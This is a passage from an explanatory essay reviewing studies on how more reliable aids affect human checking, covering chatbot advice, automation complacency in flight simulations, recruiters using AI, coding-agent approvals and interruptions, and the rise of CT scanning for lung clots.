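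Meyer and Kuchar describe an early experiment in which participants listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated whether it was likely to be there. Participants mostly gave the cue too little weight. When the cue was highly accurate, though, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound and rely on the cue, even though the sound alone was still the better guide. The alarm experiments put the evidence directly in front of participants, who could look at it in a second or two. But in jobs where people have to watch an automated system for hours or find the evidence themselves, a good tool may reduce how much they look, which is the concern of research on automation complacency.

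### Chatbots and the disappearance of "I don't know"

Alarm users in these experiments have to answer "yes" or "no". Outside the laboratory, people can often decline to judge, and a tool might change how often they do. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this possibility with AI advice in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them.

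The researchers chose questions that the language model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong, so that following its advice could not be an efficient use of a good tool. In Study 1a, participants who could ask the model for an answer to each question declined to answer 6% of the time, compared with 36% for people without AI. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b replaced it with wrong answers it had given earlier. In that study, participants declined to answer 3% of the time with AI and 44% without.

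In these first two studies, a wrong answer carried no greater penalty than saying "I don't know", so participants had little reason to decline to answer. Studies 2 to 4 added stakes for half the participants, who earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Study 3 reminded them of these stakes before each question. Study 4 displayed the AI's answer automatically instead of on request.

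| Study | Stakes | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | 10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | 10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Some of them would have answered correctly without the AI, so it must have done more than fill gaps in their knowledge.

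People were more careful with the advice when money was at stake. In Study 3, participants with stakes asked for it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without stakes, and they got more answers right. They also declined more often, but still far less often than people who had no AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that having AI would weaken the effect of stakes on how often people declined, but they found that stakes and AI affected the rate almost independently.

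With those payoffs, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Participants in Study 3 who had money at stake but no AI answered 59% of the questions, and 46% of their answers were correct, so they were already slightly too willing to answer. Participants with AI answered 92% of the questions, and only about 17% of their answers were correct. They lost an average of six cents per question, compared with half a cent for the group without AI.

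Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people decide they know enough to respond. But the confidence ratings in Study 2 could also mean that people overestimated their chance of being right. Among participants with stakes, average confidence was 37.7 out of 100 without AI and 73.5 with it. Without stakes, it rose from 29.6 to 75.9. If people with AI believed they were about 74% likely to be right, they didn't need to lower their threshold below 50% to answer. Their error would then be the one in the last row of the alarm example.

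That mistake was easier to make than it looks from the figures. The participants didn't know which model they were using or that the researchers had picked questions to make it fail. Several stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often got five of the six questions right when Marcoccia and colleagues tried them, so someone used to such models had some reason to trust an answer about a film. The experiments show that people accept bad advice from a source that may have a good reputation, but they didn't test how people treat a chatbot that is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues call this the main open question.

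In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and let some of them consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions randomly set the chatbot to give either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people with no chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the tempting one.

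Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer *cognitive surrender*. A high rate of accepting errors doesn't by itself prove excessive reliance, because the ideal user of a 95%-reliable alarm would accept an even larger share of its errors. But this chatbot was right only about half the time.

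Even so, access to the chatbot helped a little. When right and wrong advice were equally common, people's average accuracy was about 51%, five percentage points higher than without the chatbot. Good advice helped more than bad advice hurt, so if people had used the chatbot in the same way at every level of reliability, it would have needed to be right only about 36% of the time to avoid lowering average accuracy. Their confidence rose from 65% to 77%, a larger increase than in their accuracy.

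Incentives and feedback together had a larger effect than stakes had in the film experiments. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants could win money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among participants who had neither incentives nor feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad. The experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't show which of them mattered.

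### Whether the chatbot's reliability made any difference

If people demand less evidence because a tool is reliable, they should demand more when the tool is worse. Marcoccia and colleagues never varied the quality of the advice between participants. In Shaw and Nave's study it varied only by chance, and the people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Jones, Wong and colleagues varied it deliberately in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026).

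In their experiments, university students answered questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% adopted the chatbot's answer if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in half of them, and 61% if it had been wrong in all four. The second experiment gave no feedback, and the chatbot's earlier accuracy made almost no difference. The figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

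These students were unsure of their answers to the final question, so they were easy to persuade. The third experiment was a harder test, because students had already answered its final question correctly and were, on average, 95% sure of their answer. Jones and colleagues also randomly chose which students received feedback. Among those who did, 67% switched from their correct answer to the chatbot's when the chatbot had always been right, and 21% switched when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

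The 67% probably reflects a sensible response to what those students had seen, rather than a failure of judgement. They had watched the chatbot get all four questions right, and had learned that two of their own four answers were wrong, although they had been very sure of them. Given that record, they had good reason to trust the chatbot over themselves on the fifth question, and it was wrong only because the researchers had arranged it. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a good track record lowering the evidence that people demand. It also shows that people will occasionally accept an error even when they are justified in demanding less evidence.

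Without feedback, students relied on the chatbot when it was available, whatever its record. Their reliance was high from the first conversation, before there was any record to judge, and four conversations did not make them more wary. Their own knowledge gave them some protection. In first conversations where the chatbot disagreed with them, all about questions they felt sure of, it persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The chatbot was instructed to be as persuasive as possible and was allowed to lie, so an ordinary assistant's mistakes may be less convincing.

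The third experiment also helps explain why people underuse alarms and overuse chatbots. Some students saw only a single line stating which answer was correct. This hint changed 17% of final answers, while conversations changed 42%. The hint is much like an alarm, and students who saw it mostly kept their own answers. A chatbot also gives reasons, which people may treat as further evidence for its answer, even though they come from the same source and so are not independent evidence.

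Bartlett and McCarley's participants also knew how often their aid was right and could see the evidence themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually has neither advantage. If such users can't observe the chatbot's reliability, a more accurate model gives them no new reason to check less, so their decisions should get almost the full benefit of the improvement. Based on Shaw and Nave's figures, people who kept using the chatbot in the same way would solve about 69% of the puzzles if it were right 95% of the time, up from 51%. A decline in its accuracy would affect their decisions just as fully, and they would have no feedback to help them notice it.

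## Monitoring by pilots, recruiters and users of coding agents

Unlike participants in the alarm experiments, people who supervise automation at work usually have to look for evidence themselves, by glancing at a gauge, opening a CV or reading an agent's code. If the tool is nearly always right, most checks find no errors, so people may check less often. If they skip a check when the tool is wrong, they have no independent evidence of the error.

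### Watching gauges in a flight simulation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiments to show that complacency about automation can harm performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

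*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had described the same design in more detail, with 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, in which the pointer on one of four gauges drifted off centre. If the automation caught the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If it missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press a key before the fault cleared by itself. The automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) in every block for some participants, and nine (56.25%) for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates from block to block. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the other two tasks, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed.

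In the first block, people with constant and alternating automation did about equally well. From the second block on, the alternating group caught significantly more of the automation's failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning. The constant group then began to catch more malfunctions, but never reached the level of the alternating group.

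The harm came from the automation's reliability never changing. Parasuraman and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and stop revising it if each later encounter is the same. The results do not show that people check less when automation is more reliable. Among participants with constant automation, those whose routine caught 87.5% of malfunctions did not differ significantly from those whose routine caught 56.25%. That comparison was weak, though, because the 24 participants were split among four subgroups and those with the better automation had only two failures per block to catch.

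If the two levels produced equal vigilance, the better automation was much safer in normal operation, because it left two malfunctions per block for the person to find instead of seven. More malfunctions could have gone undetected with the better automation only if people with the poorer automation caught more than five of their seven and people with the better automation caught almost none of their two.

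The balance changes when the automation fails completely. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could then limit human performance even if the automation had previously been at least 99% reliable, but they didn't test automation that reliable. Researchers have since described a similar trade-off, in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. How long people have gone without doing the task themselves may also matter. In another experiment from the 1992 report, participants handed one task to the automation for ten minutes, then took it back and performed it about as well as before.

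Competing demands on attention seem to be part of the cause. Participants in the 1993 study caught failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, however reliable the automation was. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### How much checking would have been enough

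A low detection rate does not by itself show complacency. NASA's coding manual for aviation incidents defined complacency as resting on an "unjustified assumption" that the system was in a satisfactory state, but the experiments set no standard for what was justified. Participants did three tasks at once, and checking the gauges took attention from the other two. Whether they checked too seldom depends on how serious a missed malfunction was compared with a lapse in steering, and the 1992 report describes no consequences for either.

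*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the standard by assigning penalties to the ways people divide their attention in a simulation of this kind and calculating which pattern of looking has the lowest penalty. The best pattern was the same whatever the automation's reliability. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation were less efficient by this measure than the others, which suggests complacency. But they became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

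The ideal amount of checking can stay the same as automation improves, even though the value of a check depends on the error rate. In the 1992 experiment, a malfunction that the automation missed was visible for ten seconds, so anyone who wanted to catch them all had to look at least once every ten seconds, or 60 times per block, whether there were seven to find or two. Someone willing to miss a few had more reason to consider the error rate, because 60 looks would catch seven faults with the poorer automation and only two with the better one. If looking takes much effort, a person with the better automation could reasonably look every 20 seconds and catch about half.

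There is still some reason to think that participants with constant automation checked too little. Those with alternating automation had the same instructions and caught far more failures, and their steering and fuel management were not measurably worse, so the extra checking seems to have done little harm to those tasks. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small decline in them, but that decline would have to be weighed against a large difference in detection.

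### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Recruiters who use AI advice must decide how much of each application to read themselves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. He told them to judge candidates only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the correct decisions. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

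Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter to one of four conditions: no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time ("bad AI"), one that was right about 85% of the time ("good AI"), or one that was always right. Recruiters knew what accuracy to expect. They judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning each time whether they had been correct. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, which they judged without feedback. Each application showed only a name and buttons that revealed parts of the CV, so clicks and time directly measured how much evidence the recruiter gathered.

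Recruiters with the bad AI gathered the most information, spending more time and clicking more often than those in any other condition, including no AI. The difference in time was especially clear when compared with recruiters who had the good AI. Recruiters with the bad AI were also less likely to follow its advice, as they should have been. All three AIs improved accuracy compared with having none, but recruiters with the bad AI were slightly more accurate than those with the good one.

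How much better the recruiters did depends on the measure. Dell'Acqua scored each decision as right or wrong, and also on a scale from 1 to 10 that included the recruiter's stated confidence. An extremely confident recruiter scored 10 if right and 1 if wrong. The difference between the good and bad AI was statistically significant only on this second scale. But a firm choosing whom to interview cares mostly about the decisions, and the second score can rise without any extra correct ones, for instance if people become less sure of their mistakes.

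The behavioural economist Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, estimated the percentages of correct decisions from the paper's regression results:

| Condition | AI alone | Recruiter's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Bad AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Good AI | 85% | 74.4% |

A ten-point improvement in the AI therefore did not measurably raise recruiters' accuracy. Collins disputes the usual explanation. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the good AI would have been right 85% of the time. Recruiters were right only 74.4% of the time, so they must have overruled more correct recommendations than incorrect ones, with the difference equal to about 11% of all applications. They may have read the CVs less carefully, but they lost accuracy by disagreeing with the AI too often, as most participants in the alarm experiments did.

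The results for experienced recruiters fit this reading. They did better than inexperienced recruiters with the bad AI, but worse with the good AI and with the perfect AI, where every disagreement is a mistake. Using assignment to the good AI as a stand-in for following advice, Dell'Acqua also estimates that following the good AI more often made recruiters less accurate. But assignment also changed the quality of the advice and the time recruiters spent, so this estimate cannot isolate the effect of following the advice.

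Collins has further doubts about the headline result. The instructions gave different accuracy figures for the two AIs and also described them in different words. The good AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the bad one had performed "well" and made "some". Either the wording or the figures could have changed how people worked. Collins also says the preregistration emphasised the confidence score, although he could not check it because it was under embargo. Dell'Acqua's paper states that both measures were preregistered. Collins expects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, but is more hopeful about the differences in time and effort.

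Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which a recruiter checks an application only when the AI leaves enough doubt to make checking worthwhile. Suppose that half the candidates are good and a check takes effort equal to a tenth of the value of a correct decision. The recruiter then checks whenever the AI's signal leaves the chance of a good candidate between 10% and 90%. Under the paper's equations, if the AI is right 75% of the time by itself, the recruiter checks 80% of applications and gets 99.0% of decisions right. If the AI is right 87.5% of the time, the recruiter checks 41% and gets 98.4% right. The recruiter is better off because saving about half the effort outweighs the slight loss of accuracy, but the employer may not be.

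This result holds only if checking is much more accurate than the AI. In the model, checking always reveals the right answer, though Dell'Acqua notes that a more realistic model would drop this assumption and expects the same tension to remain. The real recruiters were right about 72% of the time when they worked alone, so their attention could add much less. A better AI could well make the outcome worse in this way in a job where careful people catch nearly everything, unlike the task in the recruiter experiment.

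That leaves little support for choosing a worse AI. Dell'Acqua writes that the best combined performance "may require lower quality AI", but also recommends designing systems to keep people engaged. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* stresses the need for engagement. By Collins's figures, the best choice for this task would have been to use the good AI without the recruiters.

### A small improvement that reverses the best strategy

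People can also defer too much to an AI for reasons unrelated to effort. Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Working with AI*, model someone who has independent evidence without having to gather it and weighs it correctly. A tiny improvement in the AI can still make that person's decisions worse, because being wrong alone is worse for them than being wrong with the AI.

In one of their examples, someone has to decide whether a case is normal or an anomaly, and 60% of cases are normal. The person's own evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time. The AI is right about 75% of the time, and its errors are independent of the person's. When the two agree, the decision is easy. When the AI answers "normal" but the person's evidence suggests an anomaly, the case is still slightly more likely to be normal because most cases are, so the person goes along with the AI.

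In the reverse case, the AI flags an anomaly but the person's evidence suggests that everything is normal. With a 75%-accurate AI, this happens in 18 of every 100 cases. Twelve of those are normal and six are anomalies, so the person has a two-thirds chance of being right.

An impartial person would overrule the AI. But in this example, a person who overrules it loses twice as much if they are wrong as they gain if they are right, compared with going along with it. They therefore need to be at least two-thirds sure. If the AI is slightly less than 75% accurate, the person's confidence is just above that threshold, and they trust their own evidence. Lagziel and Tsodikovich call this a *guided* strategy, because the person uses both sources. If the AI is slightly more than 75% accurate, the person's confidence drops just below two-thirds and the best strategy becomes *AI-led*, meaning they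 do whatever the AI recommends.

The threshold for overruling the AI has not moved, but the final decision is now correct 75% of the time, the same as the AI, down from 81% under the guided strategy. Under the AI-led strategy, the person gets six of those 18 cases right instead of 12. Lagziel and Tsodikovich call the point where this drop happens the *dependency threshold*. Beyond it, decisions become more accurate as the AI does, but the AI has to reach 81% before they are as good as they were just before the drop.

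The drop comes entirely from the payoffs. If the reward for being right alone equaled the penalty for being wrong alone, the person would keep using both sources until the AI was about 86% accurate. At that point, following the AI is exactly as accurate as combining the two, so switching would not lower accuracy. An employer could therefore avoid the problem by changing who gets blamed for errors. Too much credit for beating the AI has the opposite effect and leads the person to ignore it altogether. In a mirror-image example with an 80%-accurate AI, this happens once the person's own accuracy rises just past 75%, and correctness again falls from 81% to 75%.

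The drop is a mathematical result, and how often it happens depends on how people feel about disagreeing with a machine. Lagziel and Tsodikovich cite a study of tennis umpires that estimated that being overruled by AI causes significant psychological discomfort. Many workplaces probably add to that discomfort, because an employee who overrules the software and gets it wrong has to explain why, while one who followed it can point to its recommendation.

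### Noticing that a good aid has become worse

Trust based on a good record is justified only as long as the tool stays that good. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much worse an aid has to become before people notice. It reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was right either 75% or 90% of the time. After at least 60 training trials, the aid's reliability stayed the same or fell by five or ten percentage points. Over the next 100 trials, participants checked each of its outputs and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable.

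The study's fitted model implies these chances that a typical participant would report a failure within the 100 trials:

| Actual loss of reliability | Aid began at 75% | Aid began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues found that people who started with the better aid needed a bigger decline before they reported one. After 100 trials, an even chance of a report required a loss of 2.5 points for the aid that began at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that began at 90%.

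But participants with the 90% aid noticed a decline at least as well as those with the 75% aid. A five-point loss raised their chance of reporting a failure by 46 percentage points, compared with 37 for the weaker aid, and they raised far fewer false alarms when nothing had changed. They seem to have needed stronger evidence before reporting a failure, which Tan and colleagues attribute to their expecting the aid to do well. Their task was also easier in one respect, because a five-point loss increases a 90% aid's errors by half, from about 10 to 15 in 100 trials, but a 75% aid's by only a fifth, from 25 to 30. Whether their caution was sensible depends on how often aids deteriorate and how harmful a false report is compared with a missed failure.

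Time mattered more than the aid's starting accuracy. In the model, the chance of reporting even a ten-point loss in accuracy within 20 trials is about 14% for either aid. Hardly anyone could do much better, since a ten-point loss amounts to only two extra errors in 20 trials.

These participants were also unusually well placed to notice a decline, because they checked every output and knew that one was possible. Someone who checks only one output in ten needs 1,000 cases to verify as many results as they did in 100. If the aid has lost five percentage points of reliability, it will have made about 50 extra errors by then, and the person may still not have noticed.

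### Approvals and interruptions with coding agents

People who use coding agents choose explicitly how much to check. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. By default, it asks the user to approve each action, but the user can turn on automatic approval and let it work unattended. The user can also interrupt it at any time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 to show how both habits change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

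Interruptions did not fall as automatic approval rose, which suggests that people were not simply paying less attention. Anthropic argues that experienced users supervise differently. New users who approve every step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent proceed, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong.

Checking an agent's finished work could be better supervision than approving each step, especially for software. A single edit may be hard to judge until the other edits are in place, whereas a user who waits can run the program and see if it works. Approving every step also becomes tedious. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, gives a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. That figure doesn't show whether people read the requests, because a careful reviewer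 of a good agent would also approve most of them. But the software developer Simon Willison argues that "confirmation fatigue is real", and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely. If he is right, a user who stops approving each step may lose very little checking.

Letting the agent act first does lower the evidence threshold for each action, because the user no longer has to be satisfied before it happens. The cost formula supports this if mistakes are easy to undo. Many are, since a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. In a separate sample of individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, interrupting an agent a few seconds after it deletes a production database may not help.

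The rise in interruptions is limited evidence that experienced users watch the agent more closely. In a sample that Claude sorted by apparent cause, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came because the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would need more intervention even if they watched no more closely. The figures also leave out the bad actions that new users refused at the approval stage, so they cannot show which group caught more mistakes.

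It is also unclear whether experience itself changes people's habits. The analysis covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from other users from the start. Some of the increase in automatic approval may also come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred all along.

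The only figures that include results come from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their most difficult tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People intervened less and got better results, as we would expect if their growing reliance on the tool was justified. But a successful task can still include a harmful action, and Anthropic does not report how many such actions people missed.

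Supervision by interruption also works only while someone is watching. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so users could easily follow them. But between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests to Anthropic that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed, as well as greater model ability. People in the flight simulation caught failures well when they had only the gauges to watch, and a programmer who works on something else during such a long turn is in much the same position as they were when they had other tasks.

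## CT scans for blood clots in the lung

Hospitals have counted scans, diagnoses and deaths for decades, so their records of how people use a better tool go back further than those for coding agents. From the late 1990s, a fast and sensitive CT scan, which did not use AI, largely replaced an older test for blood clots in the lung. Doctors used it on far more patients and found many more clots, but the death rate from clots hardly changed.

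A *pulmonary embolism* is a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, usually after forming in a deep vein of the leg. Its symptoms, such as chest pain and breathlessness, more often have a less serious cause. Missing a clot is dangerous, and so is treating a patient who doesn't have one. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* (Roy, Moumneh and colleagues, 2023) reports that about half of untreated clots recur within three months. The treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that reduces clotting. In the first three months, 1.6% of patients who take one have major bleeding, and 0.2% die of it.

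The older test, the *ventilation-perfusion scan*, uses radioactive tracers to show which parts of the lungs receive air and which receive blood. A region with air but no blood suggests a clot. Doctors grade the result by how likely a clot is, and *Pulmonary thromboembolism* notes that in one large study the scan confirmed or ruled out a clot in only a third of patients. Modern versions are inconclusive far less often. In *CT pulmonary angiography*, staff inject a dye that shows up on the scan, and a clot appears as a gap in the dye. The scan takes minutes. In a later study cited in *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism*, it detected 83% of clots and gave a negative result for 96% of patients without one.

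### When to test and when to treat

A doctor who suspects a disease can do nothing, treat at once, or test first and treat only if the result is positive. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived the two probabilities of disease that separate these choices. Below the *testing threshold*, the disease is too unlikely to be worth a test, and above the *test-treatment threshold*, it is likely enough that the doctor should treat without one.

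Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, H the harm of treating someone who doesn't, and T the cost of the test, including its risks. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity (Sp) is the share of people without it who test negative. If the probability of disease is P, the average value of each choice, compared with doing nothing, is

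treat at once: P × B − (1 − P) × H

test first: Se × P × B − (1 − Sp) × (1 − P) × H − T.

The testing threshold is the P at which testing first is worth exactly zero. The test-treatment threshold is the P at which the two choices are worth the same. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, derive both without a test cost. Including it gives

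testing threshold = [(1 − Sp) × H + T] / [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]

test-treatment threshold = [Sp × H − T] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B].

Suppose that B is 4, H is 1 and T is 0.02. If no test existed, the doctor should treat anyone with a probability above 1/5, or 20%, by the same cost formula that applies to any action. With a test, the thresholds are:

| Sensitivity and specificity | Test above | Treat without testing above |
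|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.5% | 49% |
| 95% | 1.8% | 81% |

A better test therefore lowers the amount of evidence a doctor needs before testing and raises the amount needed before treating without a test. If a patient has a 4% chance of disease, a positive result on the weaker test raises it to only 14%, which is too low to treat, so the test would be pointless. A positive result on the better test raises it to 44%, which is high enough to treat. If a patient has a 60% chance, a negative result on the weaker test still leaves a 27% chance, so the doctor should treat anyway. A negative result on the better test lowers it to 7%, so the patient doesn't need the drug.

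With a better test, the share of tested patients who have the disease should fall, even if every doctor follows the formula. Imagine 500 patients with a 14% chance of disease and 500 with a 4% chance. If doctors should test only the first group with the weaker test, 14% of tested patients will have the disease. If they should test all 1,000 with the better one, the share falls to 9%. A falling share therefore doesn't by itself show that doctors test too much.

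*PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* reports that researchers applied the method to lung clots and calculated a testing threshold of 1.8%. That figure matches the table by coincidence. Doctors' own thresholds may not resemble the calculated ones. For tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues found calculated treatment thresholds of around 2% to 3%, while most doctors said they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. Doctors seem to weigh harm they cause more heavily than harm they fail to prevent.

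### More scans and milder clots

Wang, Miglioretti and colleagues (2020) followed about four million adults a year in seven health systems for *Trends in Imaging for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism Across US Health Care Systems*. Between 2004 and 2016, CT scans for lung clots rose from 1.8 to 9.9 per 1,000 people a year, while ventilation-perfusion scans fell from 1.7 to 0.9. The combined rate tripled, so doctors were doing more than replacing one test with the other.

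In Western Australia, CT scans for lung clots rose from 3.3 per 10,000 people in 2003 to 17.1 in 2015, as Youens, Doust and colleagues (2023) report in *Computed Tomography Angiography for Detection of Pulmonary Embolism in Western Australia*. The *yield*, the share of scans that find a clot, is the best available clue to how much evidence doctors had before scanning. Among emergency patients it rose from 12.7% in 2003 to 17.4% in 2005, then fell to 12.2% in 2015. The fall after 2005 is consistent with doctors requiring less evidence before scanning, but the early figures are imprecise, and the yield ended about where it began despite five times as much scanning. Hospital admissions for clots rose from 3.8 to 5.2 per 10,000 people, while deaths during those admissions stayed roughly level, at 0.50 and 0.42 per 10,000.

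Roy and colleagues describe a much steeper decline in the prevalence of clots among the patients doctors investigated, from about 25% in the 2000s to about 5% in the most recent trials. These trials took place in different countries, though, and American doctors have tended to investigate less likely cases than doctors elsewhere. Among Medicare patients in the US, chest CT use increased fivefold between 2002 and 2009, while the yield fell less sharply, from 7.3% to 5.9%.

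The share of scans that find a clot also varies widely between places with the same kind of scanner. *A multicentre observational study of the prevalence, management, and outcomes* reports clots in 14.4% of 14,300 scans at three British hospitals over six years, and *Pulmonary embolism diagnosis with D-dimer levels and computed tomography* gives 16.7% for a South African practice and 8% for North American emergency departments. The scanner makes it possible for doctors to order scans on weaker evidence, but local habits seem to determine how much evidence they require.

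In *CT Pulmonary Angiography* (2013), Schissler, Rozenshtein and colleagues examined 4,048 patients' scans from 2004 to 2009 at one New York emergency department. Scans rose from 8.0 to 10.9 per 1,000 visits, while the share that found a clot stayed around 6.6%. But the clots became milder. Among clot patients who had both a heart ultrasound and a blood test for heart damage, the share with normal results on both rose from 3 of 18 in 2004 to 13 of 28 in 2009. The department used the same scanner throughout, so sharper hardware can't explain the change. Doctors may have begun scanning people with milder illness, or radiologists may have become more willing to report small gaps in the dye. The numbers are small, and about 40% of the clot patients lacked at least one of the two heart tests.

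The share of scans that are positive has fallen more clearly in a newer use of CT, checking for suspected bleeding in the gut. Prasad, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *Computed Tomographic Angiography and Yield for Gastrointestinal Bleeding in the Emergency Department*, found that these scans grew from 0.09% to 0.7% of CT angiography examinations between 2017 and 2023, and the share that were positive dropped from 20.0% to 6.3%.

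### Why doctors scan more

*When a test is too good* (Wiener, Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) argues that the wide availability of CT encouraged doctors to lower their threshold for looking for a clot. This is an inference from the number of scans and the share that found a clot, because the studies of scanning trends did not record how likely doctors thought a clot was before they ordered each scan. Several other explanations fit some of the same figures.

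One explanation is that hospitals had more scanners. In Western Australia, other kinds of CT angiography grew three-and-a-half-fold while lung scans grew fivefold, which suggests that much of the rise had little to do with this test. But easier access also makes testing less burdensome, and the formula then justifies a lower threshold. Safer scans also justify a lower threshold, and UW Medicine's *CT scan radiation doses fell substantially in past decade* (2026) reports lower doses. CT can also reveal pneumonia and other causes of the symptoms, a benefit that the simple formula leaves out. Some of the convenience is harder to defend. A few doctors interviewed for a study cited in *Use of Computed Tomography Pulmonary Angiography in Emergency Departments* thought that ordering a scan was too easy.

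Fear of lawsuits probably matters less than fear of missing a clot. In a 2012 survey cited in the same review, doctors gave fear of missing a clot as a reason for over 55% of scans and fear of being sued for 5%. Doctors may not separate the two fears that clearly, and *Why clinicians overtest* found studies on both sides. American doctors also faced lawsuits before the modern scan arrived in 1998, so fear of lawsuits alone can't explain the timing.

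Payment per scan is a poor explanation for the rise in scanning. It gives hospitals a reason to use expensive machines, and Youens and colleagues list it as a risk factor for overtesting in Australia, but four of the seven American health systems belong to Kaiser Permanente, which insures the patients it treats and so has less to gain from extra scans. Professional guidelines are an even poorer explanation, because five American medical societies advised against scanning low-risk patients between 2012 and 2014. Growth had already slowed to about 3% to 4% a year starting in 2010, and scanning kept increasing after the advice.

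Clots may also have become more common as populations aged and chronic illness spread. Wiener and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because the main risk factors did not rise in step with diagnoses. Roy and colleagues add that diagnoses of clots in the leg veins alone stayed fairly stable.

Low yield can also come from scanning the wrong patients. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (2016) compares doctors who see similar patients and finds enormous differences in how often they test for lung clots. Those who test more have lower yields, as expected if they have a lower threshold for testing. But doctors also fail to direct scans to the patients at highest risk, which reduces yields by a third. By the paper's estimate, this misallocation costs more than overuse. A hospital would not correct it just by telling doctors to scan less.

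### Real clots that need no treatment

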